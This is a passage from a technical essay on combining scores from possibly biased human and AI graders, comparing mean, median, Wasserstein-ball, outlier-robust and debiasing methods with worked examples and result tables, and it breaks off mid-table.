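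These failures happen because the bias favours one output over the other. If the same six graders added 3 points to both outputs, every rule in the table would rank A and B correctly, although the scores would be too high to compare with a fixed threshold.

### A radius of one standard deviation

The last column of the table uses a conservative score whose radius is the standard deviation of the panel's scores. It gets the first three cases right, including the one where the mean and the median both fail. This radius penalises disagreement, so A loses points when only some of its graders inflate its score, while B loses none.

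However, with eight biased graders, the rule gives A a score of 5.2 when A deserves 4. If B had deserved 5 instead of 6, A would have come first.

Whether such a radius is large enough to contain the honest scores depends only on the share of biased graders. When honest graders are exact, the standard deviation is b√(α(1 − α)), so both the bias in the mean and the radius are proportional to *b*, which cancels. A radius of *k* standard deviations is at least αb when

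$$\alpha\le\frac{k^2}{1+k^2}$$

Subtracting one standard deviation is enough to offset a bias that up to half the panel shares. Two are enough for up to 80% of the panel, and three for up to 90%. No multiple is enough when everyone shares the bias, because the standard deviation is then zero. In the fourth case in the table, every grader gives A a 7, so the rule subtracts nothing.

The protection also works in only one direction. When six graders subtract 3 points from B, the bias lowers B's mean to 4.2 and the penalty for disagreement subtracts another 1.5, so B falls below A even though the mean still ranks the two correctly. A minority can also cause this. If three graders subtract 3 from B, its mean is 5.1 and its median is 6, both above A's 4, but the mean minus one standard deviation is 3.7. With a radius of two standard deviations, one such grader in ten is enough to bring B down to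 3.9.

A spread-based radius therefore works well if graders who share a bias are likely to overrate outputs, and badly if they are likely to underrate them. A developer who worries about flattering or overconfident answers may accept that trade-off. But if the graders dislike unfamiliar or unwelcome answers, the radius would make their bias worse.

### Why the scores alone can't settle it

Suppose an answer receives six scores of 7 and four of 4. If it deserves 4, the majority scored it 3 points too high, and if it deserves 7, the minority scored it 3 points too low. The ten scores are the same in both cases, so any rule that treats graders alike must return the same number. Because 4 and 7 are 3 points apart, that number will be wrong by at least 1.5 points in one of the cases. The median returns 7, which is either correct or 3 points too high. The mean returns 5.8, which is either 1.8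 points too high or 1.2 too low.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, give the same argument for data in general. If half of a dataset is real and the other half is a copy shifted by a large amount, nobody can tell from the data which half is real.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that looking at many answers instead of one isn't enough by itself to identify the careful graders. When fewer than half the raters are reliable, an adversary can create a group of dishonest raters who behave exactly like the reliable ones, except that they apply their ratings to a shuffled list of items, so each group is internally consistent. Ordinary graders who share a taste can have a similar effect without conspiring, because they will agree with one another on answer after answer. A rule that gives more weight to graders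 who agree with the panel would then favour the six over the four, whichever group was right.

The usual solution is to assume that most graders are honest, which is what makes the median attractive. If most graders may be biased, we can't assume this, and we need something other than the scores to replace that assumption.

A Wasserstein ball of radius 1.8 allows for both explanations, because the observed scores are at a distance of 1.8 from a panel that unanimously gives 4 and 1.2 from one that unanimously gives 7. Within the ball, the answer's mean score can be anywhere from 4.0 to 7.6. An answer that all ten graders score at 6 has a range of 4.2 to 7.8 at the same radius. The ranges overlap almost completely, so they don't settle which answer is better. This is useful to a developer who can collect more information, but it doesn't correct the bias, and the developer must already have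 suspected a bias of about this size to pick a radius of 1.8.

Charikar and colleagues propose a more compact output than an interval, a short list of candidates, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. For the ten scores above, the list would be 4 and 7. If the honest graders make up at least 40% of the panel and all agree, the list needs at most two entries, because only two groups of that size fit in a panel.

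### Trusted scores on some of the items

A few scores from someone the developer trusts can show which candidate is right. This is useful when the same graders score thousands of answers, because checking a handful shows which group of graders to believe about the rest. It would add little for a single answer, since the developer could just use the trusted score.

Suppose the six biased graders and the four unbiased ones differ by 3 points on every confident-sounding answer, and an unbiased expert rescores some of these answers with noise of standard deviation 1.6. On a single answer, the expert's score will be closer to the biased group's about 17% of the time. If the developer averages over several answers, the chance of siding with the biased group falls to 3% with four answers and about 0.2% with nine. The rescored answers must include ones that trigger the bias, because the two groups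 don't differ on plainly worded answers.

In general, Charikar and colleagues expect the number of trusted data points to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. They call combining a large untrusted dataset with a small trusted one the semi-verified model. *A Data Prism* (2017) gives a similar result for crowds answering yes-or-no questions. If some fraction of the workers are reliable, the number of verified answers needed to get most questions right doesn't grow with the number of questions. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) extends the approach to learning a simple cut-off rule when most of the workers are adversarial.

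These guarantees can be loose. When the honest share *h* is below half, the best candidate from Charikar and colleagues' method for estimating a mean is within roughly σ/√*h* of the truth, where σ is the distribution's standard deviation. With σ at 1.6 points and *h* at 40%, that is about 2.5 points, which isn't much use on a ten-point scale. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) addresses this weakness. Trusted points can only be used to choose from the list, so if every candidate is inaccurate, the chosen answer will be too.

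Steinhardt and colleagues designed a complete procedure for ratings. It looks for groups of raters who favour the same items, then uses the manager's own ratings of a few random items to choose which group to trust. The reliable raters may differ in harshness, provided that they rank items in roughly the same way. The number of ratings each person must give doesn't depend on the number of raters or items when the two grow together, but it can still be enormous. To find the best tenth of the items with an average loss of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, when 40% of raters are reliable, the formulas give about 1,000 ratings by the manager and 1.6 million by each rater, before constants and logarithms. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number required of each rater could probably be lowered. The result shows that it is possible to find good items even when most raters are biased, but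 the procedure isn't practical for a real panel.

### Correcting AI judges with human labels

Developers can also use trusted labels to measure a bias directly, without sorting graders into groups. Suppose an AI judge gives 10,000 of a model's answers an average score of 7.0. People score 200 of these answers, chosen at random, and the judge's scores for those 200 are 1.2 points higher on average. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected average of 5.8. If the gaps between the judge's and people's scores have a standard deviation of 1.6, the correction has a standard error of about 0.11. A developer could then subtract a further 0.19 as a radius, for a conservative score of about 5.6. The radius again covers only sampling error, so it shrinks as people score more answers.

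Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this subtraction to the training of language models. Their debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO) starts from the ordinary DPO loss on a large set of comparisons with AI labels. It then subtracts an estimate of the error that those labels cause:

$$\hat L_{\text{DDPO}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\hat Z_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\big[\ell(\hat Z_j)-\ell(Z_j)\big]$$

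Here ℓ is the DPO loss on one comparison, Ẑ is the AI's label and Z is the human's. The first sum covers the N comparisons that only the AI judged, and the second covers the n that both judged. The weights w correct for any difference between the models that wrote the two sets of responses. On average, the AI's errors in the first sum cancel those in the second, so the method doesn't require the AI's labels to be mostly right.

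The method becomes less precise as the AI and the humans disagree more often. In the performance bound that Xia and colleagues prove, the error due to the human set is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is the rate of disagreement and n is the number of human labels. If the AI and the humans disagree on a tenth of comparisons, keeping this part of the error at a given level takes a tenth as many human labels as it would if they disagreed on all of them.

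In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues created the AI labels by flipping 40% of the original labels at random, then restored the correct labels for a random 20% of the comparisons. The flips are noise rather than a shared bias, and 60% of the labels were right even before the correction. A further dialogue experiment comes closer to shared bias. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the AI labels, and a much larger one, Qwen3-30B, supplied labels in place of people. The two sets of labels matched on 62% of comparisons. The table shows how often an automated judge preferred the trained model's responses to the reference responses, at a setting that makes the model's output nearly deterministic.

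| Experiment | DPO on the mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 40% of labels flipped | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, 40% of labels flipped | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from the small model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO closed about 90% of the gap between the mixed labels and the fully trusted ones when the errors were random, but only about 60% when they came from a weaker model. The 60% figure warrants some caution because Qwen3-30B both supplied the trusted labels and judged the results, and no people took part.

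Xia and colleagues also tested DIPO, which estimates the probability that a person would prefer one response to another without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. With two language models as labellers on the summary task, it raised the win rate only from 77.6% to 79.0%, compared with 84.3% when all labels were trusted. None of the experiments used labels that were mostly wrong, so they are stronger evidence for the correction in general than for its use against a biased majority.

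### Known reliability

For yes-or-no labels, knowing how often each grader is right can be enough to correct a shared bias. Five independent graders who are each right 30% of the time produce a correct majority only 16% of the time. A developer who knows their accuracy can reverse the majority verdict and be right 84% of the time. With 25 such graders, the reversed verdict is right 98% of the time.

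*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) compares majority vote with the Bayes-optimal rule, which uses each grader's accuracy to work out the more probable label. Accuracy can depend on the item, for example on whether a comment mentions a particular social group, so the model can represent a prejudice that most graders share about that group.

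Majority vote approaches the truth as the crowd grows if the graders' average accuracy is above one half. If the competent graders are right at least 80% of the time and the others may always be wrong, more than 62.5% of the crowd must be competent. If the competent graders are right only 60% of the time, more than 83% must be competent. The Bayes-optimal rule has a much weaker condition and fails only if the graders, taken together, are too close to guessing. Under this rule, a grader who is right 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time.

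Singer and colleagues simulated a mostly wrong crowd of 3 to 40 graders, whose accuracies ranged from 20% to 60% on one group of items and from 10% to 60% on the other. They measured the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the two groups in how often the combined label is "yes". Half of the true labels in each group were "yes", so the true gap was zero. As the crowd grew, the gap approached zero under the Bayes-optimal rule but not under majority vote. A gap of zero doesn't show that the combined labels are accurate, because a rule that got every label wrong would also have produced it.

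The same paper shows that majority vote can magnify a bias that graders share. Suppose 25 independent graders each say "yes" to 55% of the items in one group and 45% in the other, a gap of 10 percentage points. If every item in a group is equally likely to get a "yes" from each grader, the majority says "yes" to about 69% of the first group and 31% of the second, a gap of about 39 points. The average share of "yes" votes would still differ by only 10 points. Majority vote is the median of yes-or-no scores, so this is another case where the mean distorts the result less than the median.

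Graders' labels alone can't establish how accurate the graders are. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, a crowd that is right 70% of the time produces the same pattern of labels as a crowd that is right 30% of the time when every true answer is reversed. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates accuracies from the labels alone, needs a further assumption to choose between these two cases. In the simulation, it approached the true gap only "to some extent", as Singer and colleagues put it.

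Estimates of graders' accuracy can be too noisy to help, even when they are based on correct answers. Singer and colleagues estimated accuracies on two real datasets by counting each grader's errors against the known answers. The Bayes-optimal rule did best on predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, where groups of 20 people had judged the same 50 cases. Majority vote did better than the Bayes-optimal rule on online comments, which had a median of four labels each. They attribute this to graders who were already reliable and had often labelled too few comments for a good estimate.

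### Known direction or known size

If a developer knows that biased graders only add points, the ten scores of 7 and 4 are no longer ambiguous. The answer must deserve a 4, because a true score of 7 would mean that four graders had subtracted points.

*Estimating minimum effect with outlier selection* (Carpentier, Delattre and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this for normally distributed noise. Its example is a network of pollution sensors in a city, where local sources can raise a reading above the background level but never lower it. Because errors only go up, the background level can be identified as long as at least one sensor is clean, whereas if errors could go either way, it would be impossible to identify once half the readings were corrupt.

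The best estimator is then a quantile below the median, plus a correction. The correction matters because low scores can also come from noise. If ten graders are all honest and their noise has a standard deviation of 1.6, their lowest score will average about 2.5 points too low. If a fixed share of the panel is biased, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(ln *n*) as graders are added, so going from 10 graders to 1,000 reduces it by about 40%.

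A developer who knows both the direction and the size of a bias can correct for it directly instead of optimising for the worst case. If a pilot study shows that graders give confident answers 1.8 extra points on average, the developer can subtract 1.8 from the mean score of each confident answer. The Wasserstein ball suits a developer who knows roughly how large the bias is but not its direction, because the radius limits the size of the bias without specifying a direction.

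Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing the method with robust satisficing, in which the decision-maker sets an acceptable loss and picks the decision whose loss rises most slowly above it as the distribution moves away from the data. In their theory and simulations, the Wasserstein ball does better when the size of a shift is known but its direction isn't, while robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the decision-maker badly underestimates the size. They tested the methods on stock control, where the decision affects how much harm a shift in demand can do. Switching to robust satisficing wouldn't improve a single consensus estimate under absolute error on an unbounded scale, because every estimate's worst-case error rises by one point for each point the scores move.

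## Versions that discount suspect scores

Output B's panel gave it scores of 3, 7, 9, 9 and 9. If the 3 came from someone who misread the question, it makes sense to leave it out, which raises B's mean from 7.4 to 8.5. The worst-case rules keep it. The conservative score gives the 3 the same weight as every other score, and the KL penalty at β = 2 gives it 78% of the weight.

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, trace the difference to when the data go wrong. In distributionally robust optimisation, the decision-maker starts with clean data, and the trouble comes later, when the decision takes effect in a world that differs from the sample. The opponent moves second, so pessimism makes sense. Robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with outliers, starts from data that already contain errors. The opponent has made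 its move, and the statistician can look for the most favourable way to undo it. The two problems are

$$\min_{x}\max_{Q\in\mathcal B}\mathbb E_Q[h(x,\xi)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{x}\min_{Q\in\mathcal R}\mathbb E_Q[h(x,\xi)]$$

where 𝓑 is the ambiguity set and 𝓡, the rectification set, contains distributions that the data might have had before the errors crept in.

Careless and biased graders corrupt the scores before anyone combines them. On this account, a plain Wasserstein ball is the wrong tool for handling such graders, but it still suits sampling error and later changes, such as a shift to users whose tastes differ from the graders'.

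Pessimism and optimism can lead to different estimates even when the loss is the same. With squared error, a 2-Wasserstein ball and no ends to the scale, the pessimist's estimate is the mean at every radius. Blanchet and colleagues describe a result by Jiang and Xie in which an optimist with squared error arrives at the median. The optimist may reweight the n scores in any way that satisfies a constraint on the weights:

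$$\min_{c}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^n w_i(\xi_i-c)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1{w_i}=n^2$$

For a given c, the best weights are inversely proportional to each score's distance from c. If c is 9, B's 3 gets a third of the weight of its 7, because it is three times as far away. Substituting these weights turns the sum into the square of the average absolute error, which is smallest when c is the median. The weights need not add up to 1, so choosing them is slightly less restricted than choosing another distribution.

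In robust statistics, the model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964 assumes that a fixed share of the data comes from an unknown, arbitrary distribution. In a harsher model, an adversary inspects the sample and replaces a share of it with arbitrary values. A Wasserstein ball allows small errors by every rater but only a few large ones. Real panels probably contain both widespread small errors and a share of arbitrary scores, and several groups have tried to handle the two together.

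### A distance that forgives a share of the scores

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, change the distance itself. Their model of the damage has two steps. Every score may shift a little, by at most ε on average, and then an adversary replaces a share α of the scores with anything at all. The matching distance is

$$W^{\alpha}(P,Q)=\min_{P'}\ W(P',Q)$$

where P′ ranges over the distributions that differ from P in at most a share α of their weight. In other words, one may first replace the scores that cost most to transport, and only then measure the ordinary distance.

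If ten careful graders would all give an answer 7, the ordinary distance is 0.6 whether one of them gives 1 instead or all ten give 6.4. With α at 10%, the new distance is zero in the first case and 0.54 in the second, so it distinguishes one large error from a small error that everyone shares.

The optimisation problem then takes the worst case over a ball in the new distance:

$$\min_x\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal G:\ W^\alpha(\hat P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_Q[h(x,\xi)]$$

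The set 𝒢 contains the distributions that the clean data could plausibly have, such as those with limited variance. Without this restriction, the opponent could send a share α of the scores to infinity if the scale is unbounded.

For the basic distance, the guarantee bounds the excess loss, meaning how much worse the chosen decision does on clean data than the best possible decision. The bound is

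$$s\left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\alpha}+2\,\tau(2\alpha)\right)$$

Here s is the steepest slope of the loss at the best decision, and τ(2α) is the furthest that deleting a share 2α of any distribution in 𝒢 can move it. Nietert and colleagues allow α up to 49%. They also prove that, up to constants, no method can do better over a broad class of losses with the basic distance. They note that ordinary Wasserstein optimisation lacks this protection, because in some simple regressions a share of corrupted data can make its excess loss infinite.

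The bound weakens long before α reaches 49%. For absolute error, s is 1. If we know only that honest scores have a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, deleting a fifth of their distribution can move its mean by 0.8 points, so the second term is at least 1.6 when a tenth of the graders are corrupt. When four in ten are corrupt, it is at least 6.4, which makes the bound almost useless on a ten-point scale. Stronger assumptions about honest scores would give tighter bounds.

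Nietert and colleagues report that their version beat ordinary Wasserstein optimisation on simple regression and classification tasks with contaminated data. Those tasks fit a model to many records, so the results are indirect evidence about combining a handful of scores. To make the computation manageable, the method starts with a rough outlier-resistant estimate of the mean and restricts 𝒢 to distributions centred near it. For a single panel, that estimate already gives a developer most of what they want.

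### Whether the opponent removes the right scores

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) accept that a ball in the new distance can contain the distribution that matters, but argue that the formulation handles corrupt training data badly. One of their three objections is that its error bounds grow with the dimension of the data. This hardly matters for a panel, because a single score has one dimension, but it would matter for a reward model with thousands of features.

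They also argue that when the order p of the Wasserstein distance is below 2, the formulation cannot express the most basic task in robust statistics, estimating a mean from contaminated data. Nietert and colleagues require a loss that grows no faster than the distance raised to the power p, and squared error, the usual loss for estimating a mean, meets that condition only if p is at least 2. The same problem made the worst case infinite for the plain ball. It disappears if the rating scale has a minimum and a maximum, or if a developer uses absolute error.

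The remaining objection, which applies to panels of any kind, is that an outlier with a large loss stays in the data and counts for more. Li and colleagues prove that as the radius shrinks to zero, the problem becomes a variant of conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the loss over only the worst outcomes. This happens because an opponent allowed to discard a share of the data will discard the cases with the smallest losses.

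Suppose the radius is zero, α is 20% (one grader in five), and scores are assumed only to lie between 0 and 10. With B's scores, removing the 3 would raise the average, so the opponent instead replaces one of the 9s with a 0. This lowers the conservative score to 5.6, compared with a plain mean of 7.4. The consensus estimate under absolute error also falls, from the median of 9 to 8. For any estimate, the opponent replaces the nearest score with one at the far end of the scale, which adds less error when the estimate is closer to the middle. A limit on variance would make both results less extreme, but the opponent would still be working against the decision-maker. "Outlier-robust" here means that the worst case allows for outliers, so a developer who expects the method to ignore B's 3 will find that it keeps the 3 and discards a higher score.

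### Cleaning first, then allowing for change

Li and colleagues propose treating the two problems separately, in line with Blanchet and colleagues' distinction. In their model, an adversary replaces a share α of the training data, with α below one half. The people or situations to which the decision is later applied come from a distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the clean one. The Wasserstein ball is therefore centred on the clean distribution, which the developer cannot see and has to estimate. They want any such method to reduce to ordinary robust estimation when the radius is zero, and to ordinary Wasserstein optimisation when there are no outliers.

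Their algorithm relies on the same simplification as for panels, which replaces the opponent with a penalty proportional to the radius. What is left is an average loss over clean data that must be estimated from contaminated data. The algorithm improves the model's coefficients in small steps, and at each step it uses an outlier-resistant estimate of the mean in place of the plain average. The final error in the worst-case loss is of order

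$$\lVert w^*\rVert\,\sigma\,\zeta\,\sqrt{\alpha}$$

where w* is the best set of coefficients, σ limits the spread of the clean inputs in every direction, and ζ is the steepest slope of the loss. Because of the square root, a quarter as many corrupt records means half the error.

The result covers only linear models whose loss is convex and has a limited slope. Its main form also allows later shifts only in the inputs, not in the labels. Logistic regression qualifies, so the result should cover a reward model that is linear in fixed features of the responses and learns from Bradley-Terry comparisons. It doesn't cover a neural network trained end to end. The number of records required grows roughly as the dimension divided by α. The definition allows any α below one half, but the proof treats a share of up to 2α of the data as outliers, so the guarantee is probably most useful when corruption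 is well below half.

The same separation is easy to apply to a panel. A developer could compute an outlier-resistant average and then subtract the radius ε to allow for differences between the graders and the eventual users. With the median as the average and a radius of 0.5, B's conservative score would be 8.5 instead of 6.9. Equal radii would then preserve the ranking by median, as the ordinary conservative score preserves the ranking by mean. The protection against careless graders comes entirely from the choice of average, since the Wasserstein part only subtracts a margin.

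Li and colleagues discuss two other attempts to combine the approaches. One, called DORO, leaves out the share of the data whose removal makes the result look best, then takes a worst case over the rest. Its designers proved results about the ideal solution but gave no bound on how close their algorithm comes to it. The other uses a form of transport that can create or destroy weight, subject to a penalty, and adds a second penalty based on prior knowledge of which data are suspect. It outperformed the method of Nietert and colleagues in its designers' experiments, but it has no explicit guarantee on the error.

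### Moving outlying scores back

Another approach is to move suspect scores towards the others. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with an optimistic version of the transport problem, in which the statistician replaces the opponent. For each candidate estimate, the statistician moves the scores to reduce the average absolute error as much as a budget δ allows, then chooses the estimate with the smallest remaining error.

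With the basic Wasserstein distance and a small budget, replacing the opponent with a helper still leaves the median as the best estimate, because the helper can reduce the average error by exactly δ whatever the estimate. This method differs by counting each move against the budget as its distance raised to a power below 1, such as the square root. Moving one score by 4 points then uses 2 units of the budget, while moving four scores by 1 point each uses 4, although both reduce the total error by up to 4 points. Longer moves can therefore reduce the error more per unit of budget, so the helper moves the most distant scores first. Each score either stays where it is or moves all the way to the estimate, except that the last one may move only part of the way if the budget runs out. With a squared distance, by contrast, every score, including the good ones, shifts a little towards the others.

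Blanchet and colleagues compared the method with the mean, the median and the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. They drew clean data from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and bad data from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a mean of 25. The table shows the average distance between each estimate and the clean data over 100 trials. Even a perfect estimate would have an average distance of about 1.60, because the clean data themselves vary.

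| Share of bad data | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Rectification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.01 | 1.68 | 1.74 | 1.62 |
| 40% | 10.01 | 2.29 | 2.46 | 1.96 |
| 45% | 11.25 | 2.84 | 3.05 | 2.25 |
| 49% | 12.26 | 4.20 | 4.40 | 2.90 |

With 20% bad data, the median was close to the true centre and rectification added little. Rectification helped more as the share of bad data neared one half. At 45%, the figures imply that the median was about 2.7 above the true centre and the rectified estimate about 1.9 above. The trimmed mean did slightly worse than the median, even though the experimenters gave it the true share of bad data.

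Rectification achieved this while moving only about a tenth of the points, however many were bad, because the budget was an average of 0.5 per point and moving one point 25 units used 5. When 45% of the scores were bad, a budget of around 2 worked best, and anything from 0.5 to 2.5 worked well. With a budget large enough to move every point, the result was no better than the median's. The wide range of workable budgets matters because a developer won't know the share of bad scores, though Blanchet and colleagues suggest choosing the budget by cross-validation.

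These conditions are easier for the method than human ratings would be. The bad data lay more than twelve standard deviations from the truth, so hardly any good data could be mistaken for them. Graders who add 3 points for a confident tone, on a panel whose noise has a standard deviation of 1.6, are less than two standard deviations away. The gain was smaller in a test on real data, which used nearly 2,000 sets of stock-option prices that a financial data firm had picked out for their outliers. The average percentage error was 29.4% with a standard smoothing method, 23.6% after removing outliers beforehand, and 22.5% with rectification, so removing outliers beforehand was enough to achieve most of the improvement.

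### Capping each grader's pull

Other rules keep every score but limit its influence on the result. Under squared error, a score's influence is proportional to its distance from the estimate, while under absolute error every score has equal influence. Huber's 1964 estimator lies between the two, with influence that grows with distance up to a threshold k and stays constant beyond it. With k at 1 point, B's estimate is 8.33, since the 3 has no more influence than the 7. With k at 2, it is 8.0. When each answer receives several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for tone, the geometric median limits influence similarly.

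The quadratically regularised median, a voting rule, adds a default value m that applies until graders move the result away from it:

$$\min_c\ \frac{(c-m)^2}{2L}+\sum_{i=1}^n|\xi_i-c|$$

Unless the solution coincides with one of the scores, it satisfies

$$c=m+L\,(\text{number of scores above }c-\text{number below }c)$$

Each grader therefore pushes the result up or down by at most L points, and changing one grader's score can shift it by at most 2L. With a default of 5 and L at 0.5, five graders who all give 9 produce a result of 7.5, while twenty such graders produce 9. Unlike the plain median, the rule pulls the results of small panels towards the default. It can also hide real differences, as with outputs A and B, which both come out at 6.5.

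The limit of 2L per grader holds however many graders are corrupt, even if they are a majority. But it only limits how far the result can move, which is a weaker guarantee than accuracy, and it restricts honest graders just as much. L must be at most about 0.083 to stop six corrupt graders out of ten from moving the result by more than 1 point. Ten honest graders who agreed completely could then move it only 0.83 points from the default.

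### When the outliers are the honest graders

The next table shows the results of these methods on the earlier panel of six 7s and four 4s, assuming that the answer deserves a 4 and the majority is biased. It also shows the largest share of corrupt scores that each method's guarantee covers.

| Method | Largest corrupt share covered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Below 50% | 7 |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein, α = 20%, radius 0 | 49% | 5.5 |
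| Robust estimate first, then a ball (using the median) | Below 50% | 7 |
| Rectification, square-root cost, δ = 0.5 | Below 50% in a two-group panel like this one | 7 |
| Huber's estimator, k = 1 | Below 50% | 6.33 |
| Quadratically regularised median, m = 5, L = 0.5 | Any, but limits movement only | 6 |

None of the methods returns 4. Rectification does the most obvious damage, because it treats the four honest scores as the outliers and uses its budget to move them up to 7. Moving all four would take a budget of about 0.69, whereas moving the six biased scores down to 4 would take 1.04. The entry for rectification is based on this comparison, since the paper's theorems describe which scores move and how far.

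The lower estimates of 5.5, 6 and 6.33 look better here, but they don't come from detecting the bias. Huber's estimator compromises between the two groups, as the mean does. The regularised median starts from a default of 5, and with sixty graders giving 7 and forty giving 4 it would return 7. The outlier-robust Wasserstein estimate is halfway between the groups because that position minimises the loss the opponent can cause. It is wrong by 1.5 points whichever group is right, and no rule can guarantee a smaller error on these scores. A developer with no other information might reasonably choose it, although the method's guarantee doesn't cover 60% corruption.

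## Tests of score aggregation against the mean and the median

A search of preprints found no published test comparing a Wasserstein ball around graders' raw scores with both the mean and the median, though one may exist. For the simplest versions of the method, algebra shows that equal radii give the same ranking as the mean, and that the consensus estimate on an unbounded scale is the mean or the median itself. A test could still be informative where radii differ between outputs or where decisions compare a score with a threshold.

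Existing tests cover parts of this question. The study with the most similar method uses a Wasserstein ball on class labels, which have no mean or median. Another study, whose data is most similar to the scores considered here, compares the mean with the median on panels of graders but doesn't use a Wasserstein ball.

### A Wasserstein ball around estimated labels

Guo and colleagues put a ball around what several crowdworkers' labels imply about an item. For a yes-or-no question, let P be the estimated probability that the true answer is "yes", and let the classifier's loss be the probability it gives to the wrong answer. As with yes-or-no preferences, an opponent with a radius of ε can lower P by up to ε. A classifier that leans towards "yes" should go all the way if P − ε is still above one half. If P is within ε of one half, leaning either way makes the worst case worse, so the best prediction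 is an even split:

$$\text{predict}\ \begin{cases}\text{yes} & \text{if } P\ge \tfrac12+\varepsilon\\ \text{no} & \text{if } P\le \tfrac12-\varepsilon\\ \text{50–50} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The same jump from the median to the midpoint occurs on a ten-point scale at large radii. It happens at small radii here because yes-or-no labels already lie at the ends of their scale. Guo and colleagues use cross-entropy in their experiments, a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. With this loss, their theorem implies a gradual change, in which the best prediction is P moved towards one half by ε.

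Because P reflects the workers' reliability, the same votes can lead to different predictions. Suppose two of three workers say "yes", and the two answers are equally common overall. P is 0.8 if each worker is right 80% of the time and 0.6 if each is right 60% of the time. With a radius of 0.15, the rule returns "yes" in the first case and no answer in the second.

With more than two classes, the prediction may be split between the most probable ones. If three classes have probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15% and the radius is 0.1, the prediction under the simple loss above is 50% for each of the top two and zero for the third. For training, Guo and colleagues turn this into a filter that keeps an item only if its most probable class is at least C times as probable as the runner-up, where C is a preset threshold.

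In the full procedure, Guo and colleagues first train two classifiers on majority-vote labels. They then compare the workers' labels with the majority label on the items the classifiers fit best, to estimate how often workers make each kind of mistake. From then on, they estimate P from one classifier's predictions and the workers' labels, filter the items, and train the other classifier against the worst case in a ball around the remaining labels.

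The main tests use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with simulated workers who mislabel about 20%, 35% or 50% of the images. The table shows the trained classifier's accuracy on new images when 30 workers were available and each image received one to nine labels.

| Labels per image | Majority vote, 20% errors | Wasserstein method, 20% errors | Majority vote, 50% errors | Wasserstein method, 50% errors |
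|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9% | 88.1% | 69.7% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 88.8% | 74.3% | 88.4% |
| 9 | 88.3% | 89.2% | 80.9% | 88.8% |

The advantage is largest when labels are scarce and inaccurate. With nine labels and a 20% error rate, it almost disappears. Three other ways of combining the labels, including the Dawid-Skene method, did about as well as majority vote.

It's unclear how much of the advantage comes from the Wasserstein ball. Ordinary training on perfectly correct labels gave 88.6%, and the Wasserstein method matched this even when half the labels were wrong. Better labels alone could hardly raise accuracy above 88.6%, so training two classifiers together probably contributes too. When Guo and colleagues varied the radius from 0.001 to 0.06, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between roughly 85% and 88%, and was lower near zero and at the largest radii. Changing the radius therefore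 affects accuracy, but by much less than the method's 17-point lead over majority vote at the highest error rate with one label per image.

Better estimates of the workers' mistakes helped more. With 200 simulated workers, replacing simple counting with a more careful estimate raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points. When Guo and colleagues added their procedure to other methods at the highest error rate, it raised the accuracy of a weak method from 67.9% to 85.8%, but that of a strong one only from 82.5% to 84.4%. This fits the ball's purpose of protecting against a poor estimate of P.

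The gains were smaller with human labels. On CIFAR-10N, where three people labelled each photograph, the method reached 88.3%, compared with 82.8% for majority vote and 87.2% for the best of the other methods in the main comparison. On LabelMe, which has 59 human annotators and about 2.5 labels per image, it beat the best of those other methods by 0.1 points, well within the standard error of 0.7. GeoCrowdNet, which appears only in a supplementary comparison, reached 84.6% on LabelMe, compared with 83.4% for the method. Adding the Wasserstein procedure to GeoCrowdNet raised its result to 86.2%.

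The simulated workers made mistakes independently, so the CIFAR-10 experiments test the effect of noise and provide little evidence about shared bias. The procedure would probably handle shared bias badly, because it identifies workers' mistakes by comparing their labels with the majority label. If most workers mislabelled the same kind of image in the same way, their mistakes would count as correct answers.

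### The mean and the median on panels of language models

For numerical scores, the closest evidence comes from panels of AI graders. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) compared the mean, the median of each attribute taken separately, and the geometric median on panels of three language models that scored answers on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. The geometric median treats each grader's scores as a point and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With a single attribute, it is the ordinary median.

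They measured error against reference scores on three datasets. HelpSteer 2 supplied 1,000 answers that trained people had scored from 0 to 4 on five attributes. UltraFeedback supplied another 1,000, with reference scores from GPT-4. HelpSteer 3 has human preferences between two answers, which the researchers expressed as one number from −4 to 4, so the two kinds of median coincide there. (The paper gives its sample size as 2,017 in one place and 100 in another.)

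Acharya and colleagues then replaced each grader's scores on each answer with bad ones, at rates from 0 to 50%. The error in the table is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap from the reference score.

| Injected scores | How they are made | Error of the mean and the geometric median |
|---|---|---|
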